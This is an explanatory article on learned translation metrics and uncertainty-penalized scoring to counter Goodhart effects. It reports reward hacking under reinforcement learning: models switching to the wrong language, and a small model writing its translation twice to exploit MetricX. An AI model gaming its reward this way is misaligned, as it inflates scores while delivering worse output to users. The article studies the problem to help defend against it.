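# Uncertainty-penalized and conservative scoring with learned evaluation metrics

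## Learned metrics, Goodhart effects and metric uncertainty

A learned evaluation metric is a neural network that scores generated text and is trained on human ratings of earlier texts. Such metrics are common in machine translation, where systems produce far more sentences than people can rate by hand. For years the usual automatic metric was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, a human translation of the same sentence. Learned metrics match human judgments more often than BLEU does, and developers now also use their scores to choose which of several translations a system outputs, or as the reward that trains the system. Systems optimized this way produce text that the metric overrates. One proposed remedy is to estimate how uncertain each score is and lower the uncertain scores.

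### From human ratings to a score

A standard example is COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, introduced for translation. It takes three texts as input: the source sentence, the machine translation and a reference. A pretrained multilingual language model, the encoder, processes each text separately and produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) at each of its layers. COMET mixes the layers using learned weights and then averages over the tokens, which leaves one vector per text: *s* for the source, *h* for the machine translation, *r* for the reference. It then joins *h* and *r* to their element-by-element products and absolute differences in one long vector:

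[h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

A small feed-forward network, the regression head, turns this vector into a single score, q̂. Training minimizes the mean squared error, the average of (q̂ − q\*)², where q\* is the human rating. The objective has no term for the reliability of individual scores, so the metric outputs each score without an uncertainty estimate.

The ratings come from several schemes. In a direct assessment (DA), an annotator places the translation on a continuous quality scale. These ratings are noisy, so when the organizers of the yearly WMT evaluation campaign turn them into better-or-worse pairs, they discard pairs whose scores lie within 25 points of each other. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator marks individual errors and grades their severity. Rei and colleagues counted a minor error as 1, a major one as 5 and a critical one as 10, adjusted the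 total for sentence length and subtracted it from 100. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) instead uses an MQM scale from 0 to 25 on which lower is better. A third label, HTER, measures how much a human editor had to change to repair the translation.

MQM annotation is expensive, and the MQM version of COMET learned from only about 12,000 annotated translations of customer-support messages. It still beat BLEU on most language pairs. Rei and colleagues measured agreement with human judges as the number of translation pairs a metric ranked correctly minus the number it ranked incorrectly, divided by the total. For English to German, BLEU scored 0.248 and the MQM version 0.398. A third version, which learned from better-or-worse pairs instead of absolute scores, scored 0.427, which means it ranked about 71% of pairs correctly, against 62%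 for BLEU. Learned metrics have improved since 2020, but the 71% figure gives an idea of how much error an optimizer could exploit at the time.

Quality estimation metrics score a translation by comparing it with the source text, without a human reference translation. Developers need them when no reference exists, such as when a system translates new text or trains on text in only one language. CometKiwi is the quality estimation version of COMET, while Google's MetricX works with or without a reference.

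### Two ways a metric becomes a target

The simpler use is choosing among candidates. The translation system generates N candidates for one source sentence, a quality-estimation metric scores each, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection, which translation researchers also call reranking. A reference-based metric needs a detour, since no reference is at hand. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding the candidates serve as references for one another, and the system outputs the candidate *y* with the highest average score against M sampled translations:

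(1/M) Σⱼ u(yⱼ, y)

where *u* is the metric. Comparing every candidate with every other takes about N² scorings, against N for plain best-of-N. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compared both methods with the ordinary practice of searching for the translation that the system itself finds most probable, and human raters usually preferred the metric-driven choices. So a metric can be a useful target, at least for a while.

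The other use is as a training reward. In reinforcement learning the translation model writes translations, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring output more likely. The algorithm in most of the recent translation work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of translations of the same sentence and gives each one an advantage:

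Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Translations with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable. The reward may be a single metric, such as CometKiwi in one setting of *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), or a mixture. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines COMET with a language model judge and subtracts penalties for malformed or repetitive output.

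Whether a metric is used to select translations or to train a model, a translation it overrates counts as much as one that deserves the same score. Picking the highest-scoring candidate favours overrated translations even when the metric's errors average out to zero. Selection can do only limited harm because it chooses among the outputs of an unchanged model, whereas training repeatedly updates the model toward whatever earned the reward.

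### A Goodhart effect in translation

A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization keeps raising a metric's score while true quality stalls or falls. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. Reinforcement learning researchers call the effect reward hacking or overoptimization.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a Goodhart effect in preliminary experiments for *Translation with Thought*. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to translate from German to English and in both directions between English and Chinese, using one pass over 20,000 sentence pairs from ten domains, including law, medicine and film subtitles. They tried five rewards: BLEU, COMET, CometKiwi, and BLEU added to each of the other two. When they rewarded a COMET-type score alone, that score rose while BLEU, they write, "degrades rapidly".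 They attributed the drop to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. When they instead rewarded the sum of BLEU and COMET, both scores rose.

The evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. Ye and colleagues show the fall in BLEU as a training curve without reporting numerical values, and they write in the caption of the same plot that translation quality improved under all settings. Both may be true, since elsewhere in the paper "quality" means the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, which can rise while BLEU falls. The recovery under the mixed reward is also hard to interpret, because BLEU was by then part of the target.

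BLEU gives no credit for a correct translation that is worded differently from the reference, and it correlates poorly with human judgement on single sentences. A model's BLEU score could therefore fall because its wording moved away from the reference, even if it translates just as well as before. When BLEU falls and COMET rises, it takes further evidence to determine which metric better reflects translation quality.

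Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) provide some of that evidence in *Mending the Holes*. They trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model that covers about a hundred languages, using MetricX in quality-estimation mode as the reward. They evaluated it with spBLEU, a multilingual variant of BLEU, and xCOMET, a later member of the COMET family. They gave any output in the wrong language the lowest possible xCOMET score. The spBLEU and xCOMET figures below are for translation out of their test languages.

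| Reward in training | Output in the wrong language | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and a language check | 3.96% | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 18.11 | 70.25 |

With MetricX alone, more than 90% of outputs were in the wrong language. Paraphrasing can't explain this, so the collapse in spBLEU here reflects a real loss of quality. In a preliminary run, a much smaller model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX gave this output a high score because it treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference.

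The third row is the ambiguous one. xCOMET rises by five points while spBLEU drops by more than three, which resembles what Ye and colleagues saw. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to over-translation, which means adding content that is not in the source. Outputs in that run averaged 79 tokens against 62 for the references, but the starting model's outputs averaged 83, so length alone cannot explain the drop. Adding a reward for word alignment, which checks that each source word has a counterpart in the translation, raised spBLEU above its starting level with almost no loss in xCOMET.

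Human raters can settle such cases, and Kovacs and colleagues used them in the selection setting. They drew 128 candidates per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them by MBR decoding or quality estimation. With MetricX as the target, the average MetricX error score improved from 1.58 to 0.66, while sentence-level BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1. Raters then marked MQM errors in translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs. By their ratings, selection with a single metric did no better than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The large gain in MetricX was therefore mostly illusory. The drop in BLEU was a valid warning, but its size, nearly a third, would have been a poor guide to how much worse the translations had become, if they had become worse at all.

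### Uncertainty about a score

A metric that returns only a number gives no sign of which scores to distrust. In *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021) proposed returning a distribution over possible scores instead. One of their examples has two Russian translations of "She said, 'That's not going to work.'" The first means roughly "that's not willing to work". Human annotators gave it −0.815 on a standardized scale, and COMET gave it 0.586. The uncertainty-aware version, which scores a text many times with small random changes to the network, gave a mean of 0.149 and a very wide 95% interval, from −0.92 to 1.22, which contains the human rating. For the second translation, a good one, the interval was narrower, from 0.673 to 1.374, and also contained the human rating of 0.768.

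Metric uncertainty is an estimate of how far the metric's score for a given text may lie from the human rating. It differs from the translation model's uncertainty, which reflects how firmly the model prefers one wording over others and which earlier researchers used as a sign of translation quality. After reinforcement learning, a model may produce a degenerate output with near certainty, whether or not the metric's training data contained anything like it. A penalty on metric uncertainty therefore needs an estimate from the metric itself.

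*Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues, 2022) separates two kinds of metric uncertainty by their cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as disagreement between annotators or mistakes in references. The paper gives the example of an English sentence about a bill that would extend questioning powers to children of 14 and over. The German translation is excellent, but one of the two available references is full of errors. A metric that has to compare the translation with the faulty reference has an unreliable basis for its score, and more training data would not fix that.

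Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the metric has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Zerva and colleagues compare English–Russian news, a familiar domain for the metric, with TED talks, an unfamiliar one. Uncertainty should be higher on the talks, and it was under a method that learns to predict the metric's errors. Two common methods based on repeated scoring gave lower uncertainty on the talks than on the news, so a method meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty can fail to capture it.

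Epistemic uncertainty probably matters more for an optimizer. All candidates for a source sentence share the same reference, so a bad reference should raise their uncertainty by similar amounts and leave their ranking mostly unchanged. But some candidates can be unfamiliar to the metric when others are not, and optimization tends to push output toward unfamiliar text.

The usual test of an uncertainty estimate is its error correlation, which some papers call the uncertainty Pearson score. It is the Pearson correlation between the predicted uncertainty σ̂ and the metric's actual absolute error |q\* − μ̂|, where μ̂ is the average of the repeated scores. A value of 1 means that uncertainty rises linearly with error, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation. Glushkova and colleagues obtained 0.28 for English to German against direct assessments and 0.41 against the more careful MQM ratings,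 but only 0.015 for English to Tamil. Because the measure uses absolute error, it doesn't distinguish translations that the metric underrates from those it overrates. Optimization exploits only overrating, but a penalty that follows uncertainty lowers the scores of both kinds of translation.

Like learned metrics, the reward models that developers use to train chat and reasoning systems are neural networks that learn from human judgements to turn a text into one number. But a reward model usually learns from which of two answers a person preferred, so only differences between its scores are meaningful, and it normally has no reference answer to compare the text with.

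Most work on estimating uncertainty concerns translation metrics, while most experiments with heavy optimization concern reward models. The question for both is whether lowering uncertain scores improves the optimizer's outputs. It would change nothing in the Russian example, because the good translation already had the higher score. A penalty helps only when an overrated text would otherwise have won and that text's score is uncertain.

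## Why choosing the highest score favours overrated candidates

Write a metric's score for candidate *i* as its true quality plus an error:

q̂ᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ

Even if a metric's errors average zero, the candidate with the highest score tends to be overrated, because a high score can come from high quality or from an error that raises the score, and choosing the maximum favours both.

### The optimizer's curse

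The effect is easiest to see when all N candidates are equally good. The winner is then simply the candidate with the largest error. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the average size of the largest one depends only on N:

| Candidates (N) | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1000 | 3.24σ |

Going from 10 candidates to 1000 roughly doubles the overrating. The winning score rises the whole time, and none of the rise is real.

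Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper for decision analysts. When analysts estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate, that project is on average worth less than they estimated. Auctions have a similar problem called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the term "winner's curse" to best-of-N selection with reward models.

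The candidates need not be equally good, and the errors need not be normal. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through Smith and Winkler's argument, gives a proof in two steps. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate, and the winner's quality is at most as high as the best candidate's quality. Therefore

q(winner) − q̂(winner) ≤ q(best) − q̂(best)

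The right-hand side averages zero because the errors don't change which candidate is best. So the left-hand side averages zero or less, and its average is negative whenever the errors can lead to a wrong choice.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the candidates differ more in quality. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives figures for three options estimated with errors of standard deviation 1. When the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 when their true values are 1 apart and to 0.21 when they are 2 apart, while the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%.

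Translation candidates are probably near the bad end of this range. The best 2020 version of COMET ranked about 71% of translation pairs correctly. If its errors are normally distributed, that corresponds to a typical gap of only about 0.8σ between the translations in a pair. Candidates that one system samples for the same sentence may well be even closer together.

### Equal uncertainty changes nothing

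An overrated winner can still be a good choice. If all candidates are equally good, the winner's score is too high, but the output is as good as any other. If every candidate's error has the same spread, the candidate with the highest score still has the highest expected quality. For example, if quality and error are both normally distributed with the same spread, on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score reflects better quality, whether N is 10 or 1000. Adding candidates therefore keeps improving the true quality of the output, but by less than the scores increase.

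In its simplest form, the optimizer's curse explains why gains are smaller than they look, but not why true quality would fall as optimization continues. A fall requires some other problem, such as larger errors on worse candidates. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. The familiar rise and fall is therefore one of several possible patterns.

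An uncertainty penalty can't help when every candidate is equally uncertain, because subtracting λσ lowers all the scores by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that when options have equal amounts of data, adding or subtracting any multiple of the uncertainty still selects the option with the highest estimate. In GRPO training, an equal penalty lowers each reward and the group's mean reward by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

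Uncertainty therefore matters only when it differs between candidates for the same source sentence. Much of a metric's uncertainty may not, because a faulty reference, a rare technical term in the source or an unfamiliar domain makes all the candidates' scores less reliable at once. Each error can be split into a part that all candidates for a source share and a part specific to one candidate. The shared part cancels when candidates are compared, so the σ in the table above should be the spread of the specific part alone.

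This affects how to read the usual evidence for an uncertainty method. An error correlation computed over many source sentences mixes both parts. A method that did nothing except flag difficult source sentences could achieve a respectable correlation and be of no use for choosing among translations of any one of them. (It could still help to decide which sentences to send to a human translator, since that is a comparison between sources.)

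### Unequal uncertainty and shrinkage

When the spread of the errors differs between candidates, the highest score is no longer a reliable guide. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) illustrate this in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* with a multi-armed bandit, a choice among actions whose average rewards have to be estimated from data. An estimate based on *n* observations with noise of standard deviation 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√n. If every action's true average reward is zero, the action with the highest estimate is likely to be one that appears only once or twice in the data.

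The same arithmetic applies to translations. If nine of ten equally good candidates have an error spread of 0.05 and one has a spread of 0.15, the uncertain one wins about 31% of the time, rather than the 10% expected with equal spreads. It would still win fairly often if it were somewhat worse than the rest, and choosing it would then lower true quality.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before seeing any score, suppose the quality of candidates for this source is normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation τ. The score is a second piece of evidence, with error standard deviation σ. The best estimate weights each piece by the inverse of its variance:

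E[q | q̂] = (m/τ² + q̂/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by τ²σ² and rearranging gives

E[q | q̂] = m + k(q̂ − m), with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The estimate keeps only a fraction *k* of the score's distance from the mean *m*. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the score is precise, *k* is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the score, while a very noisy score shrinks nearly all the way to *m*.

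Take a prior mean of 0.70, a prior standard deviation of 0.10 and two candidates:

| | Score | σ | k | Expected quality | Score − 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

B is the better choice even though A has the higher score. Under these assumptions, A is actually better about 30% of the time.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves two general properties of this rule. Choosing by expected quality removes the disappointment, because the winner's shrunken score equals its average true quality given everything observed. It also leads to better choices on average than choosing by raw score, and no other rule that uses the same scores can do better in the long run, because this one picks the candidate with the highest expected quality for any set of scores.

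Both properties depend on the prior being right. In the example, B stops being the better choice if the prior mean is above about 0.80, because a score of 0.90 is then much less surprising. The same happens if the prior standard deviation is above about 0.21. A prior that is much too wide barely shrinks the scores, so the curse returns. Smith and Winkler suggest estimating part of the prior from the options themselves. Here, that would mean shrinking toward a value close to the average score of the candidates for that source. This seems sensible for translation, where some sentences are much harder than others.

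### Where the lower confidence bound differs

A lower confidence bound, q̂ − λσ, needs no prior. In the example, the two candidates' bounds are 0.90 − 0.15λ and 0.84 − 0.05λ, so B scores higher when λ exceeds 0.6. B is also the choice under shrinkage.

But the two corrections differ. Shrinkage lowers a score by (1 − k)(q̂ − m), which depends on how far the score lies above the mean, while the bound subtracts λσ wherever the score lies. To reproduce the shrunken values in the example, the bound would need λ = 0.92 for A and λ = 0.56 for B, so no single penalty weight matches both. The λ needed to match shrinkage increases as the score rises further above the mean. Since winners from larger pools have higher scores, a weight that suits N = 10 may be too small for N = 1000.

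Below the mean, shrinkage raises scores and the bound lowers them, and both adjustments grow with uncertainty. Suppose C scores 0.60 with σ = 0.15 and D scores 0.62 with σ = 0.05. Shrinkage raises C to 0.67 and D to 0.64, so it ranks C higher, because an uncertain low score is weaker evidence of a poor translation. The bound ranks D higher at every λ. This difference hardly matters in best-of-N selection, because the contenders for first place almost always score above average. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where every sampled translation receives an advantage and poor ones also affect the update.

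Expected quality and the bound can also rank candidates differently near the top. With a prior mean of 0.85, A has a higher expected quality than B (0.87 against 0.84), but B still has the higher bound at λ = 1.

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, turn this into a general objection to lower confidence bounds. They examine what happens when estimates that already include the prior are penalized further for uncertainty. In one example, one action has a certain value of 0, and several others have higher expected values that are uncertain. A strong enough penalty selects the certain action despite its lower expected value. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best action, at a level that the true shortfall exceeds only 10% of the time. In simulations with up to 100 actions, they found no penalty weight at which the lower-bound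 algorithm they tested beat simply choosing the highest expected value.

The objection is sound given its assumptions, but the simulations drew the true values from the same prior that the algorithms used, and nobody has a prior that accurate for a neural metric's errors. Petrik and colleagues also accept that the bound is the right rule for maximizing the value one can count on, rather than for minimizing regret. A translation service might reasonably want that if it fears one disastrous sentence more than a hundred slightly dull ones. If the goal is average quality, adding a penalty to properly shrunken scores makes the result worse, so the reason to add one is distrust of the prior.

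### Pessimism and its guarantee

The lower confidence bound came to language models from reinforcement learning, where researchers call the approach pessimism. Ordinarily, a learning algorithm can try actions and observe the results. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such algorithms usually add a bonus to the estimated value of uncertain actions, because trying them produces useful data. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm has only a fixed log of past actions and rewards. Choosing an uncertain action produces no new data, so pessimistic algorithms subtract the uncertainty instead.

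A learned metric is in a similar position while a system optimizes toward it, because the human ratings behind the metric are fixed and no annotator rates the unusual translations that the optimization produces. Choosing one translation is simpler than most problems in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm like that of Jin and colleagues has to apply the penalty at every step of a sequence of actions.

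Suau, Agapitos and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to mobile networks in *Offline Contextual Bandits for Wireless Network Optimization*. They chose 14 settings for each cell by maximizing the average prediction of five neural networks minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Larger multiples led to settings with less uncertain predictions but also lower predicted data speeds. They had not yet tried the settings on the live network, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty improved actual performance.

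What pessimism offers in theory is a guarantee. Suppose each candidate comes with a margin *u* such that its true quality lies within *u* of its score, and suppose this holds for every candidate. Choose the candidate with the highest q̂ − u. Then

q(chosen) ≥ q̂(chosen) − u(chosen) ≥ q̂(best) − u(best) ≥ q(best) − 2u(best)

If the margins are valid, choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound (its score minus its margin u) loses at most twice the margin of the best candidate. The best candidate's score can be too low by at most u(best), so its lower bound is at most 2u(best) below its true quality. The chosen candidate's lower bound is at least as high, and its true quality is no lower than that bound. Xiao and colleagues call this inequality a folklore result, and Jin and colleagues prove the version for sequences of actions.

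The value of this becomes clear next to the same argument for the highest raw score:

q(winner) ≥ q̂(winner) − u(winner) ≥ q̂(best) − u(winner) ≥ q(best) − u(best) − u(winner)

When the highest score wins, the loss also depends on the winner's error margin, and candidates with wide margins win more often than they should. The pessimistic rule removes that term, so its guarantee gets no worse however many strange candidates are in the pool or however uncertain their scores are.

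Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain that a single large overestimate among the options can ruin the choice, while underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good option isn't underestimated. They add that in most real tasks bad options vastly outnumber good ones, so an option that wins by error will probably be bad. This claim about bad options fits the outputs of a model that reinforcement learning has pushed far from ordinary text better than it fits ten samples from a competent translation system, most of which are acceptable.

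Their analysis also shows that pessimism works well when at least one good candidate has a reliable score. Replacing the best candidate in the chain above with any other candidate *i* limits the loss to q(best) − q(i) + 2u(i). Suppose the best translation is unusually free and has a margin of 0.30, while a plainer translation is 0.02 worse and has a margin of 0.05. The first form of the guarantee allows a loss of 0.60, which makes it nearly useless, but the second form lowers the limit to 0.12.

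Xiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing three rules: choosing the option with the highest lower bound, the highest estimate or the highest upper bound. The three perform about equally well in the worst case but differ a great deal on individual problems. In a simulation with two options, the lower and upper bounds each did better on half of the problems. As the number of options grew, with a random share of them having plenty of data, the lower bound soon did better on nearly all problems. It does worse when the well-measured options are all bad and the good ones are all uncertain. That seems unlikely in a pool of ordinary translation samples, but it might happen with a metric trained on few good literary translations.

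### The assumption that can break

The proof requires the margins to hold for every candidate at once. If each score has a 5% chance of exceeding the true quality by more than its margin, then five of 100 candidates will do so on average, and their inflated scores make them more likely to be selected. With normal errors, keeping the chance of *any* such overrating below 5% requires a margin of about 3.3σ for 100 candidates and 3.9σ for 1000. A penalty weight of 0.6 is enough to choose correctly between A and B, but it is far below these values. At such weights the penalty may well improve the choice, but the guarantee no longer applies.

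A more serious problem is that a metric's errors may not be normally distributed, or similar in size across the kinds of text a system can produce. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed best-of-N selection with reward models and traced the problem to answers that the model rarely generates. High average accuracy gives little protection against such errors. Suppose a scorer is perfect on 99% of outputs and overrates the remaining 1% by 0.5. Its root mean squared error is only 0.05, but a pool of 100 samples contains at least one overrated output 63% of the time, and a pool of 1000 almost always does.

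Huang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method of choosing, pessimistic or not. In a simple case, the model generates the best answer with probability *p* and the scorer's root mean squared error is ε. In some situations, any method then loses at least ¼ε/√p on average. With p = 1% and ε = 0.05, that is 0.125, more than twice the scorer's typical error. The limit assumes that the method uses only scores and the model's own probabilities. One reason to want a good uncertainty estimate is that it would add to this information.

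Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to best-of-N selection with reward models by subtracting λ times an uncertainty estimate from each answer's score. According to the paper, the estimate must stay small on typical answers and become large on atypical ones, so that the lowered score does not exceed true quality. Subtracting the estimate does not ensure that it behaves this way. A penalty would have caught the doubled translations that MetricX overrated only if their uncertainty estimates had been high. An estimate based on disagreement among several copies of a metric will be low if they all make the same mistake.

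The optimizer's curse also applies to the penalized score, q̂ − λσ̂. If the uncertainty estimate σ̂ is sometimes too low, choosing the highest penalized score favours candidates whose q̂ is too high and candidates whose σ̂ is too low, so the winner will tend to have both errors. An uncertainty estimate that is accurate on ordinary translations can therefore still be too low on the ones that optimization selects.

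## Estimating uncertainty by scoring many times: dropout and ensembles

An ordinary learned metric gives no σ̂ to subtract. One way to estimate it is to score the same translation many times, changing the network slightly each time, and measure how much the scores vary. Glushkova and colleagues introduced this approach to translation evaluation with UA-COMET, an uncertainty-aware version of COMET. Earlier work had estimated the uncertainty of translation quality scores with Gaussian processes, which could not match the accuracy of neural metrics.

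### From many scores to an interval

For one input, UA-COMET collects N scores q̂₁, …, q̂_N and computes their mean and variance:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ q̂ⱼ

σ̂² = (1/N) Σⱼ (q̂ⱼ − μ̂)²

It then treats the unknown quality as normally distributed with this mean and variance. The interval that should contain the human rating with probability γ is

μ̂ − zσ̂ to μ̂ + zσ̂, with z = Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For a 95% interval z is 1.96, so the lower end of that interval is a lower confidence bound with λ = 1.96. Glushkova and colleagues also tried reading the ends of the interval directly off the sorted scores, without assuming a normal distribution, and got slightly worse results. Because the raw spread is usually the wrong size, they rescale the variance on held-out human ratings before they compute any interval.

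The two Russian translations of "That's not going to work" illustrate the calculation. The σ̂ values below are calculated from the widths of the published intervals.

| | Human rating | COMET | μ̂ | σ̂ | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed translation | −0.815 | 0.586 | 0.149 | 0.55 | −0.92 |
| Good translation | 0.768 | 1.047 | 1.023 | 0.18 | 0.673 |
| Gap | 1.583 | 0.461 | 0.874 | | 1.593 |

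COMET already ranked the two translations correctly, and the lower bound more than triples the gap between them. But over a third of that increase comes from averaging the scores, before any penalty. A third translation with a reliable score of 0.5 would lose to the flawed translation on the plain COMET score but beat it on μ̂ alone. An experiment that compares q̂ with μ̂ − λσ̂ therefore needs μ̂ as a third condition. Otherwise, researchers may attribute the effect of averaging to the penalty.

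### Dropout, ensembles and their costs

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off for scoring, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. Glushkova and colleagues ran COMET 100 times on every input, dropping each unit with probability 0.1. They applied dropout throughout the network because dropping units only in the layers on top of the encoder did not work.

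Each pass uses a different thinned-out version of the same network. Training fits all these versions to the human ratings, so their scores should be close together on texts that resemble the training examples. They may differ more on unfamiliar texts, where training hasn't pushed them toward a common score. The same applies to an ensemble, whose members fit the same ratings but may generalize differently to texts the ratings don't cover. In both cases the spread should reflect epistemic uncertainty.

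Glushkova and colleagues built an ensemble by training four copies of COMET from different random starts and adding the publicly released model as a fifth. Each copy has 583 million parameters and took about 34 hours to train on one GPU. Dropout needs no extra training but takes 100 passes per score instead of five. The ensemble produced more accurate scores in most language pairs, but its uncertainty estimates were not consistently better. For English to Czech, its scores had a correlation of 0.729 with human ratings, compared with 0.695 for plain COMET. They concluded that dropout was preferable because an ensemble requires training and tuning several models.

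Heavy optimization changes that comparison because it requires many more scores. Choosing among 100 candidate translations of one sentence takes 10,000 passes with dropout and 500 with the ensemble. In reinforcement learning, the scorer has to rate every sampled translation, so the ensemble's 136 extra hours of training soon look small next to the scoring time it saves.

Dropout can work with fewer passes. In the tuning runs for UA-COMET, the error correlation was 0.200 with 25 passes, 0.206 with 100 and 0.210 with 200. Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, using a quality estimation version of COMET on 116,000 translations in eight language pairs. They measured correlations of 0.201 with two passes, 0.301 with ten and 0.333 with 100.

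A small N also makes σ̂ noisy. If the scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from five of them is typically off by about a third, compared with 7% for 100. Some candidates will then win because their σ̂ is too low by chance. Five ensemble members still do about as well as 100 dropout passes, which suggests that separately trained copies differ in more informative ways.

Dropout can also make the score less accurate. Zouhar and colleagues found that the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.327 for one ordinary pass to 0.281 for the average of 100 dropout passes, although Glushkova and colleagues had found no such loss. Keeping the ordinary score and taking only σ̂ from dropout avoids this problem, but when Zouhar and colleagues did so, the error correlation fell from 0.333 to 0.134. The lower figure is the relevant one for anyone who wants to penalize the ordinary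 score. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between the score and the uncertainty measure. Dropout may itself introduce much of the error that its spread predicts.

### How well the spread predicts errors

Glushkova and colleagues tested both methods on translations from the 2020 WMT campaign. The table gives each method's error correlations, first against direct assessments and then against MQM ratings.

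| Ratings | Language pair | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | English–German | 0.284 | 0.246 |
| DA | English–Inuktitut | 0.223 | 0.319 |
| DA | English–Czech | 0.207 | 0.163 |
| DA | English–Polish | 0.199 | 0.176 |
| DA | English–Japanese | 0.165 | 0.093 |
| DA | English–Russian | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| DA | Chinese–English | 0.109 | 0.174 |
| DA | English–Chinese | 0.064 | 0.477 |
| DA | English–Tamil | 0.015 | 0.068 |
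| MQM | English–German | 0.409 | 0.336 |
| MQM | Chinese–English | 0.309 | 0.257 |

Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would have a correlation with the error well below 1, because a text with a large σ can still have a small error by chance. If errors are normal and their true standard deviation varies from text to text by 30% of its mean, knowing every σ exactly would give a correlation of only about 0.36. With 50% variation, it would be 0.51. By that standard, 0.41 is respectable and 0.015 is still useless.

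Noisy ratings explain some of the weak results. For Chinese to English, the result for the same version of COMET with dropout rose from 0.109 to 0.309 when Glushkova and colleagues replaced direct assessments with MQM ratings of the same corpus. The Tamil result is harder to explain this way, because COMET's scores there had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, one of the best in the set. A metric can therefore be fairly accurate and still have an uncertainty estimate that carries almost no information. The gap between the methods on English–Chinese also remains unexplained. Zerva and colleagues found it again with a newer version of COMET, which reached 0.083 with dropout and 0.560 with the ensemble.

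Their wider results were less encouraging. Over 16 language pairs with direct assessments, the average error correlation was 0.106 for dropout and 0.134 for the ensemble, and about 0.05 for either method when the translations were into English. On MQM ratings from 2021, the average was 0.179 for dropout and 0.128 for the ensemble. When they applied both methods to UniTE, another learned metric, dropout's error correlation was slightly negative for four of the seven language pairs out of English, so a penalty based on it would have penalized the more accurate scores slightly more. Zerva and colleagues had not tuned the settings for UniTE, and better ones might have helped.

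The most relevant comparison for optimization may be the one on the unfamiliar TED talks, where both methods wrongly gave lower average uncertainty than on news. *Within* the talks, however, the ensemble did much better than dropout at identifying the worse scores:

| MQM ratings, 2021 | News: dropout | News: ensemble | Talks: dropout | Talks: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.132 | 0.075 | 0.178 | 0.371 |
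| English–Russian | 0.136 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.271 |
| Chinese–English | 0.253 | 0.157 | 0.063 | 0.230 |

If this holds more generally, ensembles are the safer choice for the unfamiliar text that optimization produces. But the evidence is limited to three language pairs and one new domain, TED talks, which are still ordinary human language, unlike an output that contains the same translation twice. The correlations also pool many source sentences, so they are limited as evidence about candidates for the *same* sentence.

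### A constant is hard to beat

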